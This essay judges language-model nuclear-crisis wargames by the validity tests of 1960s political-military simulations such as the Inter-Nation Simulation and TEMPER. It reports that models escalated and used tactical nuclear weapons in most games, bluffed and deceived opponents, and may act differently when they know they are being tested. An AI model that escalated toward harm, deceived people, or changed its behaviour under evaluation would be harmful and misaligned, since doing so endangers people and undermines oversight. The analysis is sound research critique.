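# Judging language-model crisis simulations by the validity tests of early political-military simulation

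## Early simulated crises and the language-model studies that resemble them

A political-military simulation is a model of relations between states. People, computer programs or both play the governments and choose what each one does. Rules, umpires or another program then determine the consequences, and the next round begins. International relations researchers in the United States began building such simulations in earnest in the late 1950s to teach students, try out theories about alliances and war, and help officials think through crises. Some of them then spent much of the 1960s and early 1970s testing whether events in a simulation corresponded to events between real states.

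A newer kind of experiment has made their tests useful again. A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives; ChatGPT and its rivals run on such models. Several groups of researchers have now had language models play national leaders in a simulated crisis and recorded their choices. The results, which include arms races, sudden escalation and nuclear strikes, look alarming. Whether they should alarm anyone depends on external validity, the older researchers' term for how far what happens in a simulation holds for its reference system, the part of the world it is meant to represent.

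### One period of the Inter-Nation Simulation

Researchers tested the Inter-Nation Simulation (INS), created by Harold Guetzkow of Northwestern University, more persistently than any other early simulation. It is a human-machine simulation ("man-machine" in older texts), in which people make some of the decisions and programmed rules determine the rest. According to *Harold Guetzkow*, a web page in his honour, his parents took him to Europe in 1930, when he was a teenager, and the First World War battlefields in northern France left him deeply troubled and wondering how to prevent war.

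In the Inter-Nation Simulation (INS), several invented nations share a world. A few players, very often students, hold the top offices in each nation, including head of government, foreign affairs chief and, in many versions, an opposition leader who wants to become head of government. Play is divided into periods, and a run is one complete play through all of them. Bremer (1970), in *National and International Systems*, restated the rules as equations so that he could replace the players with further rules and turn the INS into an all-computer simulation, SIPER. Using those equations and their customary settings, we can follow a single nation through a period.

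A nation might start with 38,000 units of "total basic capability", the model's single measure of a country's productive resources. The players must divide these units among consumption, investment and arms. Each use has its own rate of return, which differs from nation to nation. At a consumption rate of 1.4, for instance, 100 units of capability yield 140 units of goods for the population. If, for simplicity, all three rates are 1 and the players put 92% into consumption, 5% into investment and 3% into arms, the nation produces 34,960 units of consumption goods, 1,900 units of new capability and 1,140 units of new force.

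Now the rules ask whether the population is content. They first work out the most the nation could have consumed if it had spent everything that way (38,000), and from this a minimum that the population will put up with:

minimum = maximum × (1 − maximum / 380,000)

For this nation the minimum is 34,200, or 90% of the maximum. For a nation twice as rich, it is only 80%. The arithmetic therefore contains a simple theory of politics, in which a rich government has money to spare and a poor one has hardly any.

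Satisfaction with consumption is 1 when the population gets exactly the minimum. Above that, it rises steeply at first and then more slowly, following the formula 1 + 55x − 41(maximum/minimum)x², where x is the fraction by which consumption exceeds the minimum. The players in the example have exceeded the minimum by about 2%, so their satisfaction score is 2.2. If they had spent everything on consumption, it would have been about 6.5. If they had moved another 2% of the budget from consumption to arms, it would have dropped to 1.

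The population also wants to be safe, so its satisfaction depends on a second score, between 1 and 10. This score compares the forces of the nation and its allies, plus half of their basic capability (because factories can make weapons later), with the same sum for every nation outside the alliance. Troops that a government keeps back to control its own people do not count. If the second score is 5.8 in the example, overall satisfaction is the average of 2.2 and 5.8, which is 4.

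Meanwhile, the players bargain, trade, give aid, join and leave alliances, threaten one another, and can go to war. No equation covers these actions. The rules set consequences for some of them, but the players decide what a foreign minister says in a conference and when to sign a treaty.

Then comes the question of who keeps office. Satisfaction matters here, but how much it matters depends on "decision latitude", a number from 1 to 10 for how far leaders can disregard the population. The chance of holding office is

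0.01 × (11 − latitude) × satisfaction + 0.1 × (latitude − 1)

With satisfaction at 4, leaders at the most democratic end of the scale have a 40% chance of staying on, and leaders at the other end have a 94% chance. Latitude itself drifts: in each period it goes up a step, goes down a step or stays put, with equal odds. (In the original INS the leaders could also try to raise it. Bremer dropped the option because players had seldom used it.)

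Very low satisfaction can cause a revolution. The probability depends on latitude and on the share of the armed forces, up to 30%, that the government has assigned to internal control. A revolution destroys a fifth of the nation's basic capability and all of its internal-control forces. Satisfaction then gets a bonus of two points in the next period and one in the period after, as if the population were giving the new regime some time.

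Most of what a nation carries into the next period is stock, which decays. Basic capability loses 2%, 5% or 10%, with equal chances, so the example nation begins its next period with 39,140, 38,000 or 36,100 units. The same investment decision can therefore lead to growth, no change or decline, depending only on chance. Force decays much faster, by 20%, 30% or 40%, so a government that stops buying arms soon has few left. The players consider the new figures, what the other nations have done and any promises that still stand, and then start the next period.

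The INS ties foreign policy to domestic trouble. Leaders who want a bigger army must take the money from somewhere, and taking it from consumption makes the population less satisfied unless the gain in security makes up for the loss. The name "INS" covers a family of designs. Bremer distinguished versions for the classroom, for laboratory experiments on matters such as the spread of nuclear weapons, and for testing and extending the model as a theory of international politics.

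### Human umpires and an all-computer world

Norman Dalkey worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force. In *Simulation of Military Conflict*, Dalkey (1967) placed simulations on a scale by how explicit and complete their rules are. He put crisis games near the bottom. In these games, teams represent nations, a control team supplies the environment, and usually nobody states the rules. He put TEMPER, a computer model in which people make no decisions once a run begins, near the top. The INS would fall somewhere in the middle.

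The loose kind is called a political exercise, or political-military exercise. Lincoln Bloomfield ran a well-known series at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), following pioneering work at RAND. The technique was still new, and Bloomfield (1959) admitted in *Political Gaming* that "the notion of grown men playing such games" still raised eyebrows.

Bloomfield (1961), in *The Political Exercise*, describes Polex II, an exercise held over three and a half days in September 1960 at a country house in Dedham, Massachusetts. Two teams of seven, mostly well-known diplomats and scholars, represented the United States and the Soviet Union. Each team included a military adviser. A control group of two umpires and five consultants played the rest of the world. The scenario was set exactly one year in the future. Part of the army in an unnamed poor country had rebelled against a pro-Western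 regime. The rebels had some popular support and no important Communist backing, and Moscow had immediately declared its support for them.

Each team wrote down its estimate of the situation, its aims and its moves, with Soviet moves on red paper and American moves on blue. The teams had no direct contact, so everything went to the umpires. The umpires and their consultants then adjudicated the moves, deciding what they caused. They drew on their own knowledge, invented outside events, and gave both teams a new situation on white paper. There were four such rounds. Under their instructions, the Soviet team had to act as the Kremlin probably would, while the American team could try a policy that no actual administration would have followed.

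Bloomfield described the umpires as permissive, with one exception. The sponsors wanted to study a military showdown, but both teams kept steering away from one. So during the second night the umpires sped up the clock and confronted each side with an unacceptable loss of position unless it at least seriously considered sending in forces. Hostilities had broken out by the time play stopped. A later report that "the exercise escalated" would be misleading if it left out the umpires' intervention.

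By early 1965 the MIT group had run nine exercises with 148 senior participants. Barringer and Whaley (1965) tried to reach them with interviews and questionnaires for *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*. The 82 who answered generally liked the technique. They rated it highest for teaching and training, next for policy planning, and lowest for research. Nearly two thirds called their own involvement intense or extreme. Barringer and Whaley thought that players mostly sharpened their sense of things they already knew. This fits the finding that most professional groups rated gaming most useful for their own line of work.

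The opposite extreme is TEMPER (Technological, Economic, Military and Political Evaluation Routine), a model from the defence electronics company Raytheon. Raytheon's *TEMPER, Volume II, The Theory of the Model* (1965) describes a program that takes data on 117 real countries as of 1 January 1961 and combines them into at most 39 "Nation-Groups". The maximum is 39 because the model divides the land surface into 13 conflict regions, each of which can hold an Eastern, a Western and a neutral group. The program advances the world a week at a time, usually for about ten years, up to the point of general nuclear war but no further.

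Each simulated week, a fixed sequence of subroutines estimates threats, conducts trade, strengthens or weakens alliances, and fights limited wars on land and at sea. A quarterly subroutine spends the military budget. It calculates what a group's forces cost to keep, shrinks them if the money falls short, and buys from a shopping list if any is left over. The model's theory of motivation is simple. Each Nation-Group has an ideal world and a perceived world, which may be mistaken, and acts to narrow the gap between them. That action may threaten a neighbour, whose own gap then widens, prompting it to act in turn. Each group acts as a single unit, so the model does not directly represent dissent and subversion inside a country. A user experiments by changing the starting values and observing the results over the simulated decade.

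Some researchers had doubts about TEMPER. In *TEMPER as a Model of International Relations*, Pool, White and colleagues (1966) reviewed the model's assumptions for the Pentagon office that used it, assessing how much scientific support each had and whether it was relevant to crisis management. They favoured more limited models that combined people and machines. Bremer, who was building an all-computer model himself, shared some of their doubts. He quoted the social scientist John Raser's view that TEMPER had passed too early to people who had to justify it by immediate use, whereas the INS stayed with its builders, who could keep repairing it.

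Oliver Benson of the University of Oklahoma wrote a much smaller all-computer model, the "Simple Diplomatic Game", in 1959. Krend (1970), in *A Reconstruction of Oliver Benson's "Simple Diplomatic Game"*, rebuilt it from the published accounts. The user picks a state to act, a target, and an intensity from 1 to 9. The scale rises from a diplomatic protest at 1 through United Nations action, a break in relations, blockade, troop movements, guerrilla warfare and limited war to all-out war at 9. The program computes what the initiator stands to gain and then how the other states respond to try to recover their losses, subject to a few common-sense limits (no war on an ally, no nuclear war without nuclear weapons). A ranked menu like this, running from mild acts to total war, is an escalation ladder. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn made the idea famous in 1965 with a ladder of 44 rungs, and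 both language-model studies described below use the same kind of menu.

Most of the money for this work came from the military. The US Navy's Project Michelson, at the Naval Ordnance Test Station in China Lake, California, sponsored the last series of MIT exercises, which dealt with deterrence. In December 1963 the station also published an early study of the INS's validity by Charles and Margaret Hermann. At Northwestern, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Defense Department's office for long-range research, supported the project on "Simulated International Processes", which included both Guetzkow's later research and Krend's reconstruction. Raytheon paid for the first stage of TEMPER with its own money, then continued under a government contract for the Joint War Games Agency. Military money also supported criticism of the simulations, since ARPA helped pay for one of the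 sharper methodological critiques of the INS, which the political scientist Stuart Thorson wrote at Ohio State University.

### Language models in the leaders' seats

A language-model crisis study keeps much of this apparatus but uses a language model as the decision-maker. The experimenters describe a nation and its situation in words, give the model a list of permitted actions, and ask for a decision. They then describe the consequences to the model in text and ask for another decision.

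*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, January 2024) describes an early and much-discussed simulation of eight nations named after colours. Each nation was a simplified and disguised version of a real country, with a short history and a set of goals, some of which clashed. Some nations wanted to overturn the existing order, while others wanted to keep it. In each run, one language model played all eight nations for 14 simulated days.

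Each day, every "nation agent" (a copy of the model with one nation's instructions) receives descriptions of all the nations, the history of the actions it is allowed to know about, and the latest changes in figures such as military capacity and national income. It writes up to 250 words of private reasoning, then picks from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to cyberattacks to a nuclear strike. It can send unlimited messages but take at most three other actions a day. The instructions say that the actions will have real-world consequences and do not mention a simulation.

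Each action changes the nations' figures by a fixed amount or percentage, much as spending changes capability in the INS. A separate language model, GPT-3.5 in every run, also summarizes the consequences of the day's actions, and the next day's instructions include this summary. Together, the fixed changes and the summaries replace the work that Bloomfield's umpires did over lunch.

Rivera and colleagues tried three openings: a neutral one with no initial event, one after an invasion of one nation by another, and one after a cyberattack. They ran five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base. GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the later training on human ratings that makes a chatbot follow instructions and avoid harm. The researchers expected it to act less carefully and reported its results separately. After each run, they sorted the actions by severity and computed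 an escalation score from them.

All five models escalated in some form, and the escalation was hard to predict. Most escalated within the 14 days even from the neutral opening. The nations tended to fall into arms races, and in rare cases one of them used nuclear weapons. The models' written reasoning included arguments from deterrence and for striking first. Rivera and colleagues recommended caution before letting such systems act in military or diplomatic affairs. They also wrote that the wording of the instructions probably affects the behaviour, so the results are specific to this set-up and are not strong evidence about how such agents make high-stakes decisions in general. The five models are now outdated, but the study remains useful for its design and because later authors keep citing it.

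In the more recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three models against one another: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three companies have since released newer models. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The players lead two nuclear-armed powers in a scenario loosely styled on the Cold War. One power has better technology, while the other has stronger conventional forces and leaders inclined to take risks.

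Seven scenarios put different things at stake, from an ally's trust to a regime's survival, and some set a deadline. Each turn has three stages. The model first assesses the situation, itself and its opponent. It then forecasts the opponent's next move and rates its confidence in that forecast. Finally, it chooses a public signal of what it intends to do and the action it will actually take, which need not match. Both sides choose without seeing the other's choice for that turn. Payne preferred simultaneous moves because real leaders must often guess what the other side is about to do. He separated the signal from the action so that the gap between them could be used to measure bluffing.

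The models choose their actions from a ladder of 30 options adapted from Kahn's. It runs from total surrender through diplomatic posturing, conventional operations and nuclear signalling to an all-out nuclear launch. The models see only descriptions of the options, without numbers or ranks, so they must judge from the wording which of two acts is more severe. Their memory of earlier turns fades, except for occasions when the opponent went far beyond its stated intentions. The program occasionally replaces a chosen move with a harsher one to simulate an accident, and only the model whose move was replaced is informed.

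The models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller types for use on or near a battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Full strategic nuclear attack occurred, but rarely. Eight of the 30 options amounted to concessions, and no model ever chose one, though models did sometimes step down to a lower level of force. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and the conflict sped up when both sides had a record of doing what they said.

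Every game had a winner, and 86% ended by knockout. Each model played twelve games against the other two; Claude Sonnet 4 won eight, GPT-5.2 six and Gemini 3 Flash four. Payne was more interested in the reasoning than in the scores. The models produced some 780,000 words of it, which he reads as evidence of deliberate deception and of real skill at thinking about an opponent's beliefs. He also claims that such simulations are a powerful tool for strategic analysis, but only if researchers calibrate them against what is known of human reasoning.

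Payne criticises earlier studies, including that of Rivera and colleagues, for typically relying on one-off decisions or simplified payoffs. This criticism does not fit Rivera and colleagues' simulation well, since it had eight nations, fourteen turns and a running history. Other differences between the two designs matter more for comparing their results. Rivera and colleagues' eight nations left room for third parties, mediators and bystanders, while Payne's simulation had only two sides. Payne's runs also began in a crisis, whereas one of Rivera and colleagues' scenarios began without any conflict.

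Neither study fits the older types neatly. Both resemble TEMPER in that no person makes decisions during a run. But Raytheon's engineers could identify the equation behind each decision a Nation-Group made, and nobody can do that for GPT-5.2. In this respect a language model is closer to the student in the INS, because the experimenter did not write how either one makes decisions and can only study them from outside.

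### Hermann's five criteria

Charles Hermann, who had worked with the INS, gave the fullest early account of how to judge a simulation in a 1967 article in *Behavioral Science*. Thorson (1974), in *The Inter-Nation Simulation Project*, the critique that ARPA helped to fund, called the article "something of a classic" and went through its argument point by point. Hermann argued that validity involves several questions, and that the answers can change with the simulation's purpose and with whether people take part in it. He proposed five criteria. The first, internal validity, concerns only the simulation, so researchers could measure it without studying a real crisis. The other four compare the simulation with its reference system.

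The simulator at a driving school can illustrate all five.

- *Internal validity*, or reliability, is how little the results vary between runs with the same inputs. A learner who brakes equally hard at the same spot and the same speed should stop in the same place every time.
- *Face validity* is whether the simulation looks realistic to the people who take part in it or watch it. The learner sits down, takes the wheel and finds that it feels like a car.
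- *Variable-parameter validity* is whether the simulation's quantities and settings match their real counterparts. The simulated car should weigh what a real one weighs, and its tyres should grip as well as real tyres.
- *Event validity* is whether the simulation produces events like those that happened. If a van slid into the ditch on an icy bend last January, a simulated van that takes the same bend at the same speed should end up in the ditch too.
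- *Hypothesis validity* is whether relationships between variables in the world also appear in the simulation. Stopping distances on real roads grow with speed, and grow further in the rain, and they should do so on the simulator as well.

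## Deciding what the simulation stands for and what claim it must support

In his 1967 article, Hermann pointed out that a political simulation that serves one objective well can be "strikingly unsatisfactory" for another. A driving simulator, for example, may be good enough to teach a beginner to change lanes but useless to an engineer who wants to know how a new tyre behaves on ice. So before applying any of Hermann's five criteria, one has to ask how the results will be used.

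*Theories and Forecasting in International Relations* (Hermann, Phillips and Thorson, 1973) counts simulations as theories and defines a theory as valid with respect to a purpose to the extent that it achieves that purpose. By this definition, we can't say whether the Inter-Nation Simulation (INS) is valid without first naming a purpose.

They listed six purposes for a simulation: to discover alternatives, to evaluate the outcomes of alternatives, to predict, to instruct, to construct hypotheses and theories, and to explore universes that do not exist. These purposes place very different demands on a simulation. If the aim is to discover alternatives, a game that produces ten foolish ideas and one good one has succeeded, because people can judge the good idea on its merits. But if the aim is to evaluate outcomes, and the simulation shows a blockade ending in a settlement and an air strike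 ending in war, the user has to rely on the simulation for those outcomes, because nobody can check them just by thinking them over.

When a simulation is used for instruction, the test is what the students learn. Thorson knew of only a few studies that compared the INS with more traditional methods such as case studies, and they had not found it clearly better. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, describes a wargame in which language models write detailed scenarios so that officers can practise building a campaign repeatedly. Nobody needs to show that these scenarios forecast anything, but a student could still learn a false theory of war from them.

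A simulation's purpose also determines how accurate it has to be. Hermann and colleagues imagined a scholar whose theory estimates how often members of opposing alliances deal with one another at various levels of conflict. Even a modest fit with the data would support the theory. They contrasted this with a theory that estimates how many missile launchers the Soviet Union or the United States could build without the other noticing. A government deciding whether to sign an arms treaty based on that estimate would need far better accuracy. Hermann and colleagues added that chance, the usual benchmark in statistics, may be the wrong one. The user needs a simulation that does better than whatever else is available, which in a foreign ministry might be an official who has followed the country for twenty years.

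Guetzkow had published a shorter list of three uses in 1969. He thought scholars could use simulations to fit their separate theories together and find the gaps. They could also organise empirical research around a simulation, checking each of its assertions against the world. Officials could use simulations in making policy, both to keep a "box score" of failures and successes and to try out alternative plans. Thorson added teaching and what he called design, which means looking for new institutions instead of the best move within the existing ones. A designer varies the model itself and asks which version works best, so a close match with the present world matters less.

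### Three parts and three grades of match

Thorson divided every simulation into three parts: the reference system, the representation and the operating statements. The representation is a simplified world of objects and their relations that stands for the reference system. The operating statements are the rules that make this world run, written in a programming language, English or a mixture of the two. In the INS, the representation contains nations, offices and units of capability. The operating statements include the formulas for satisfaction and office-holding and the instructions to the players.

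If any of the three changes, the result is a new simulation. Thorson complained that researchers too often wrote as if the INS consisted only of its representation. Charles and Margaret Hermann, for example, used the INS to simulate the outbreak of the First World War. They were applying it to a new reference system, and evidence that it resembled the states of the 1960s would not automatically apply to the Europe of 1914.

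Guetzkow thought it far too strict to require a one-to-one correspondence between a representation and its reference system, as some philosophers of science had. Thorson thought it undesirable as well, because a perfect copy of the world would be as hard to understand as the world. A useful model groups things together, as the INS does when it counts every farm and factory as "basic capability". There are several ways to do this and still preserve some of the reference system's structure, and Thorson distinguished three grades of correspondence.

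Take a house in winter, where the heating comes on at about six every morning and goes off at about nine.

The weakest grade requires only that the same inputs lead to the same outputs, which Thorson calls "behavior preserving". A timer set to six and nine meets this standard and will agree almost perfectly with the house through an ordinary January.

A stronger grade is a match in internal changes, or "function preserving". In the real house the rooms cool overnight, and a thermostat starts the boiler when they reach 17 degrees. A simulation of this grade has a temperature of its own, which falls and rises in step with the real one. To put it mathematically, let h be the rule that translates a state of the house into a state of the simulation. Then

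h(next state of the house) = the simulation's next state, starting from h(present state of the house)

It makes no difference whether one waits an hour and then translates, or translates first and then runs the simulation for an hour.

The strongest grade is a match in structure, called "structure preserving". At this grade, the simulated temperature results from simulated walls, windows, a boiler and a hall thermostat, connected as they are in the house.

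Nobody could tell the three simulations apart during that ordinary January. But on an exceptionally cold night, the real rooms cool to 17 degrees at three in the morning, and the house's boiler starts. The simulation that tracks temperature also starts its boiler at three, while the one that follows a timer waits until six. If the owner wants to know what double glazing would save, only a simulation that includes windows can help.

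According to Thorson, most of Hermann's article concerned ways to establish a match in outputs, which was also the aim of the main efforts to validate the INS. For policy use, he thought one would probably want at least a match in internal changes. Many of the INS project's own papers had warned against relying on it heavily in policy-making. The cold night example suggests why Thorson's standard is appropriate. Officials seldom need a simulation for ordinary cases; they want to know about a move that nobody has tried or a crisis unlike the ones on record, and a simulation's agreement with familiar cases is weak evidence that it will be right about unfamiliar ones.

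Thorson also pointed out that choosing between policies requires ranking their outcomes, not just a realistic simulation, and he considered such ranking very difficult for whole societies. In the language-model studies, Rivera and colleagues score actions by severity and Payne counts who won, but a minister could not use either measure to decide whether abandoning an ally is worse than running a small risk of nuclear war.

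### Leaders, advisers and theories

In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne announced his results and asked how today's leading models would fare in a nuclear crisis, "and why would we care?" The second question has at least three possible answers, each with its own reference system. On Thorson's scheme, a reader who moves from one answer to another has changed the simulation and needs new evidence, even though the games are the same.

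The most ambitious answer is that the models stand for human leaders. Supporting it would require, at a minimum, evidence that experienced officials make similar choices when they play the same scenario under the same rules. That would show that the outputs match for that scenario. Before using the simulation to advise a real government, one would also want evidence that things that change a leader's mind, such as a rival's apology, a mutiny or lack of sleep, change the models' choices too.

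In a wargame for NATO defence attachés, AI played the adversary. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on the game by the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University, found that the AI produced "highly rationalized state behavior" that could leave out the leader's psychology, the regime's incentives and political volatility. Its moves might look sensible to an observer, but they would be a poor guide when the real adversary did something that only made sense in terms of a power struggle at home.

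The models' written reasoning does not fill this gap, even though Payne's models produced a lot of it and it reads like deliberation. The text that a model writes before it chooses is another output, and it may or may not describe the computation that led to the choice. If a model writes about credibility the way Kennedy's advisers talked about it, then more of its outputs match theirs, but we have no more evidence than before that the internal changes match.

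Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, who both work with wargames, reject the comparison with leaders. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that games played only by language models provide data on language models. They call it a "category error" to treat these games as wargames, because a wargame is a way to study human judgment under pressure. They also suggest that training data may explain why the models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written about how to back down or end a nuclear war early. Governments overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and records of the closed-door meetings in which officials doubt their own threats rarely reach the training data.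 Panda and Reddie present this explanation as plausible but admit that reasoning about how models weigh such material is very uncertain.

Their explanation is a good reason to expect a mismatch with real leaders. The "category error" argument is less convincing. By the same logic, the INS produced data on American students, and its builders knew that. They thought the students might stand for leaders in some respects, and they worked hard to find out whether they did. Thorson's scheme allows a language model to stand for a president, but this would take evidence, and a language model is less like a president to begin with than a student is.

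A more modest answer is that the model stands for a similar system that a government might one day consult in a crisis. Tests could provide evidence for this if they gave the model the same task, instructions, information and tools that such a system would have in real use, and had the same sort of person read its advice.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) comes closer to this than Payne's games do. The model plays strategic adviser to Alpha, a fictional nation competing with Beta for a resource called "oranium". Pressure runs from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch), and only Alpha has nuclear weapons. The experimenters wrote nine rounds of escalation in advance, so the model makes a single choice, in the tenth and last round. The history is fixed and only the language of the text varies, so any difference in the choices has to come from the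 language. Such an effect would matter to anyone who planned to use the model as an adviser, whether or not any statesman has ever behaved the same way.

Finally, the games might stand for a theory of how crises work. Payne saw faster escalation between sides that kept their word. One could treat this as a hypothesis about credibility in general. Guetzkow hoped simulations would help connect hypotheses of this sort with others.

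For this use, the theory behind the simulation must be explicit. Hermann and colleagues wanted forecasts to come from a deductive theory, meaning a set of sentences that includes all their logical consequences. They excluded the "mental images" held by experts on the Soviet Union, even though such experts are sometimes right. When two experts disagree, the cause is often an unstated assumption. It is also impossible to change one part of an expert's mental image and see what happens to the rest.

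A language model has much the same defect. An experimenter can state every rule of the game and still not know what the model has brought to it from its training. If escalation then happens faster, the cause may be the stated rules or something in the model, and the experimenter cannot tell which from the games alone. League and Dawson (2026) ran a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed nations with a fierce border dispute. In their paper's full title, they follow the question *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* with "We Don't Know." A run can only suggest a hypothesis. A researcher then has to write the hypothesis as explicit rules, as Bremer did with the decisions of INS players, and test whether the result still appears.

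### Does a study of the model need to match anything?

The older validity tests compare a simulation with historical events such as the July crisis of 1914 or the arms races of the 1960s. Defenders of the language-model studies can reply that if the question is how GPT-5.2 behaves, no historical comparison is needed, because the experiment studies GPT-5.2 itself. Even Panda and Reddie accept that such games can teach us about "machine psychology", Payne's term for the models' own patterns of behaviour.

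This is right for a narrow claim. The games themselves are sufficient evidence that three models nearly always went nuclear under Payne's rules. But few people claim only that. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks LLMs Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, a policy brief on the results of Rivera and colleagues, repeats their call for caution and warns policymakers that turning high-stakes decisions over to autonomous agents can lead to significant escalation. Because that warning is about using models to make such decisions, the experiment supporting it has to match that use.

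The simulations work fairly well as a warning against handing decisions to models, because the models in both studies did decide for themselves. A warning also needs less support than a recommendation, since it only has to show that a danger is real enough to look into. However, few governments currently propose to give models the authority they had in these studies. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points to a provision in the US defence authorisation act for 2025 that calls for keeping a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, and to a late 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that AI should never have the authority to launch. The article also predicts that AI will not have that authority in the future, because nuclear use will always come down to politics. That prediction goes further than the evidence supports, since governments can change or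 ignore laws, as the article concedes.

A model is more likely to advise than to decide. Rautenbach, in *Play to prevent*, expects the final say on the use of force to remain mostly with humans, and wants to know where the dangers of AI influence lie. Studying that influence requires a different experiment, which compares decisions people make with a model's advice to those other people make without it. Games between models can't show how advice affects officers. Officers might learn to discount an aggressive model, which might then do little harm, or they might stop asking questions because a mild model calmly gave them percentages, which could do a lot of harm.

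A test can put the model in the right role and still not match how it will be used. In the oranium game, a launch eliminates the opponent and ends the game, so the model is advising a country that faces no retaliation or aftermath. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) asserts. Rivera and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences, but a model may still respond as if it were in a test.

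The defence therefore works only against a demand for historical accuracy. A study of the model does not have to reproduce the events of 1914, but it still has to resemble the situation room where someone might use the model.

### What builders told their users

In the 1960s, the people who built a simulation did not always decide how it was used. Raser's complaint about TEMPER stemmed from this problem, since its owners had to use it in policy immediately. In 1969, in passages that Bremer quotes, he compared an early simulation to a skeleton. The researcher starts with the few units and relationships that are best known and hopes to add flesh through repeated runs and new data. Because no simulation of society will closely match the structure of its subject at that stage, Raser wrote, the pertinent question is whether the builders care most about having a "product" or about a process. TEMPER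 had become a product, and Raser expected its weaknesses to become permanent.

This standard is awkward to apply to a language-model simulation because researchers can revise the scenario and the rules but cannot repair the model that makes the decisions, which a company supplies as a finished product. The company will replace the model before long for reasons unrelated to the simulation, and researchers will then have to re-establish with the new model any match they had established with the old one.

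Some builders stated what their simulation was for. In the spring of 1984, Stanford University's Center for International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) ran a simulation of a US-Soviet crisis in Germany as part of a course on arms control and disarmament. The summary of CISAC's *Inadvertent War in Europe* says the purpose was to understand how such a war might occur and how better to avoid it, not to predict whether it would occur. The organisers considered the exercise useful for what it revealed about difficult policy dilemmas and about the chances for misperception, misjudgment and escalation when two sides interact.

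The disclaimer about prediction lowers the burden of proof. Showing that a war could start in a certain way requires a believable path, which a single run may supply, and others can then examine and dispute each step. Showing "how better to avoid it" requires more. Suppose the simulated war began with a misread troop movement and a reader concluded that the superpowers should announce all troop movements in advance. That advice may be excellent, but it assumes that the misreading caused the war in the simulation and would do so in Europe. The disclaimer does not cover this claim about internal changes.

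The recent studies also carry warnings. Rivera and colleagues limited their results to their own set-up, and Panda and Reddie call Payne's paper more carefully caveated than most headlines about it. But such warnings tend not to reach the people who act on the results. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) reports that AI used nuclear weapons "in 95% of simulated conflicts" without mentioning that there were 21 conflicts, all fought by three models under one set of rules.

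### The case for using AI wargames now

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation thinks that no responsible government can let a computer decide to use nuclear weapons. He also thinks that the Pentagon should use AI to estimate how an adversary would respond to American strikes, as one input among several. In his example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. A model might then estimate a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance that China does nothing, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Peters argues that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it can predict these responses better than people can.

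Everything depends on that "if", and the two halves of the article also have different reference systems. Payne's result concerns AI as a decision-maker, and it supports the refusal to give AI that role. The Hainan percentages concern Chinese leaders. A model that uses nuclear weapons in almost every game it plays might still forecast other people's behaviour accurately, but somebody would have to check that its forecasts for Beijing do not simply reproduce its own behaviour. There is no series of comparable crises against which to test the 2% figure. An undated article in War on the Rocks warns that adding AI to wargames without a clear understanding of their purpose risks "a false sense of precision", and a commander reading "2%" on a screen seems a fair example of that risk.

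Leo Keay makes a more careful case in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence institute RUSI. Keay agrees that Payne's abstract scenarios reveal little about real-world escalation, and builds more concrete ones, including a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. Keay gives the model doctrine, historical cases and wargame findings, requires it to weigh escalation against restraint explicitly, and runs the simulation hundreds of times under varying conditions. A side tends to turn to nuclear weapons when it is about to lose the regional war, well before the state itself is in danger. Nuclear use usually stays limited, and clean victories are rare.

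Keay writes that the goal is exploration, not prediction. Evidence about nuclear war is so thin that refusing to use AI would itself be a risk, because officials would have narrower evidence and smaller samples. Bremer made a similar argument for computer models in 1970, drawing on the systems theorist Jay Forrester. Complex systems are counter-intuitive, so choices based on experience with simpler ones often have the opposite of the intended effect. Simulation might therefore be the only effective way to judge a policy's long-term consequences.

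This argument works well for discovering alternatives. If one of Keay's runs turns up a route to war that no planner had considered, the planners are better off. But some of the findings go beyond exploration. The finding that nuclear use is most plausible when defeat looms in the region is a claim about governments. Keay supports it by noting that tabletop exercises with people led to the same conclusion. Since Keay had also built insights from such exercises into the simulation, the agreement at least partly reflects those inputs. Repeating the simulation hundreds of times doesn't fix this, because the extra runs add evidence about the simulation, not about governments.

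Others want the institutions in place first. The policy group ARI proposes a Crisis Simulation Center of Excellence under a "Wargaming Czar" who would report directly to the Secretary of War. The centre would standardise the adoption of AI, establish "effectiveness metrics" and help to bring the National Security Council into high-level exercises. The metrics are the urgent task, because without them the centre would be standardising the use of AI before anyone had measured its worth, and would face the same pressure for immediate use that Raser saw in TEMPER.

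*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes casual wargames, which people play for entertainment, from serious ones, which experts use to explore the implications of decisions. A 2026 position paper by Glenn Matlin and Mark Riedl took a stricter position on serious wargames and argued that no language-model wargame should inform policy without an auditable safety case. An auditable safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Outsiders must be able to inspect both the argument and the evidence.

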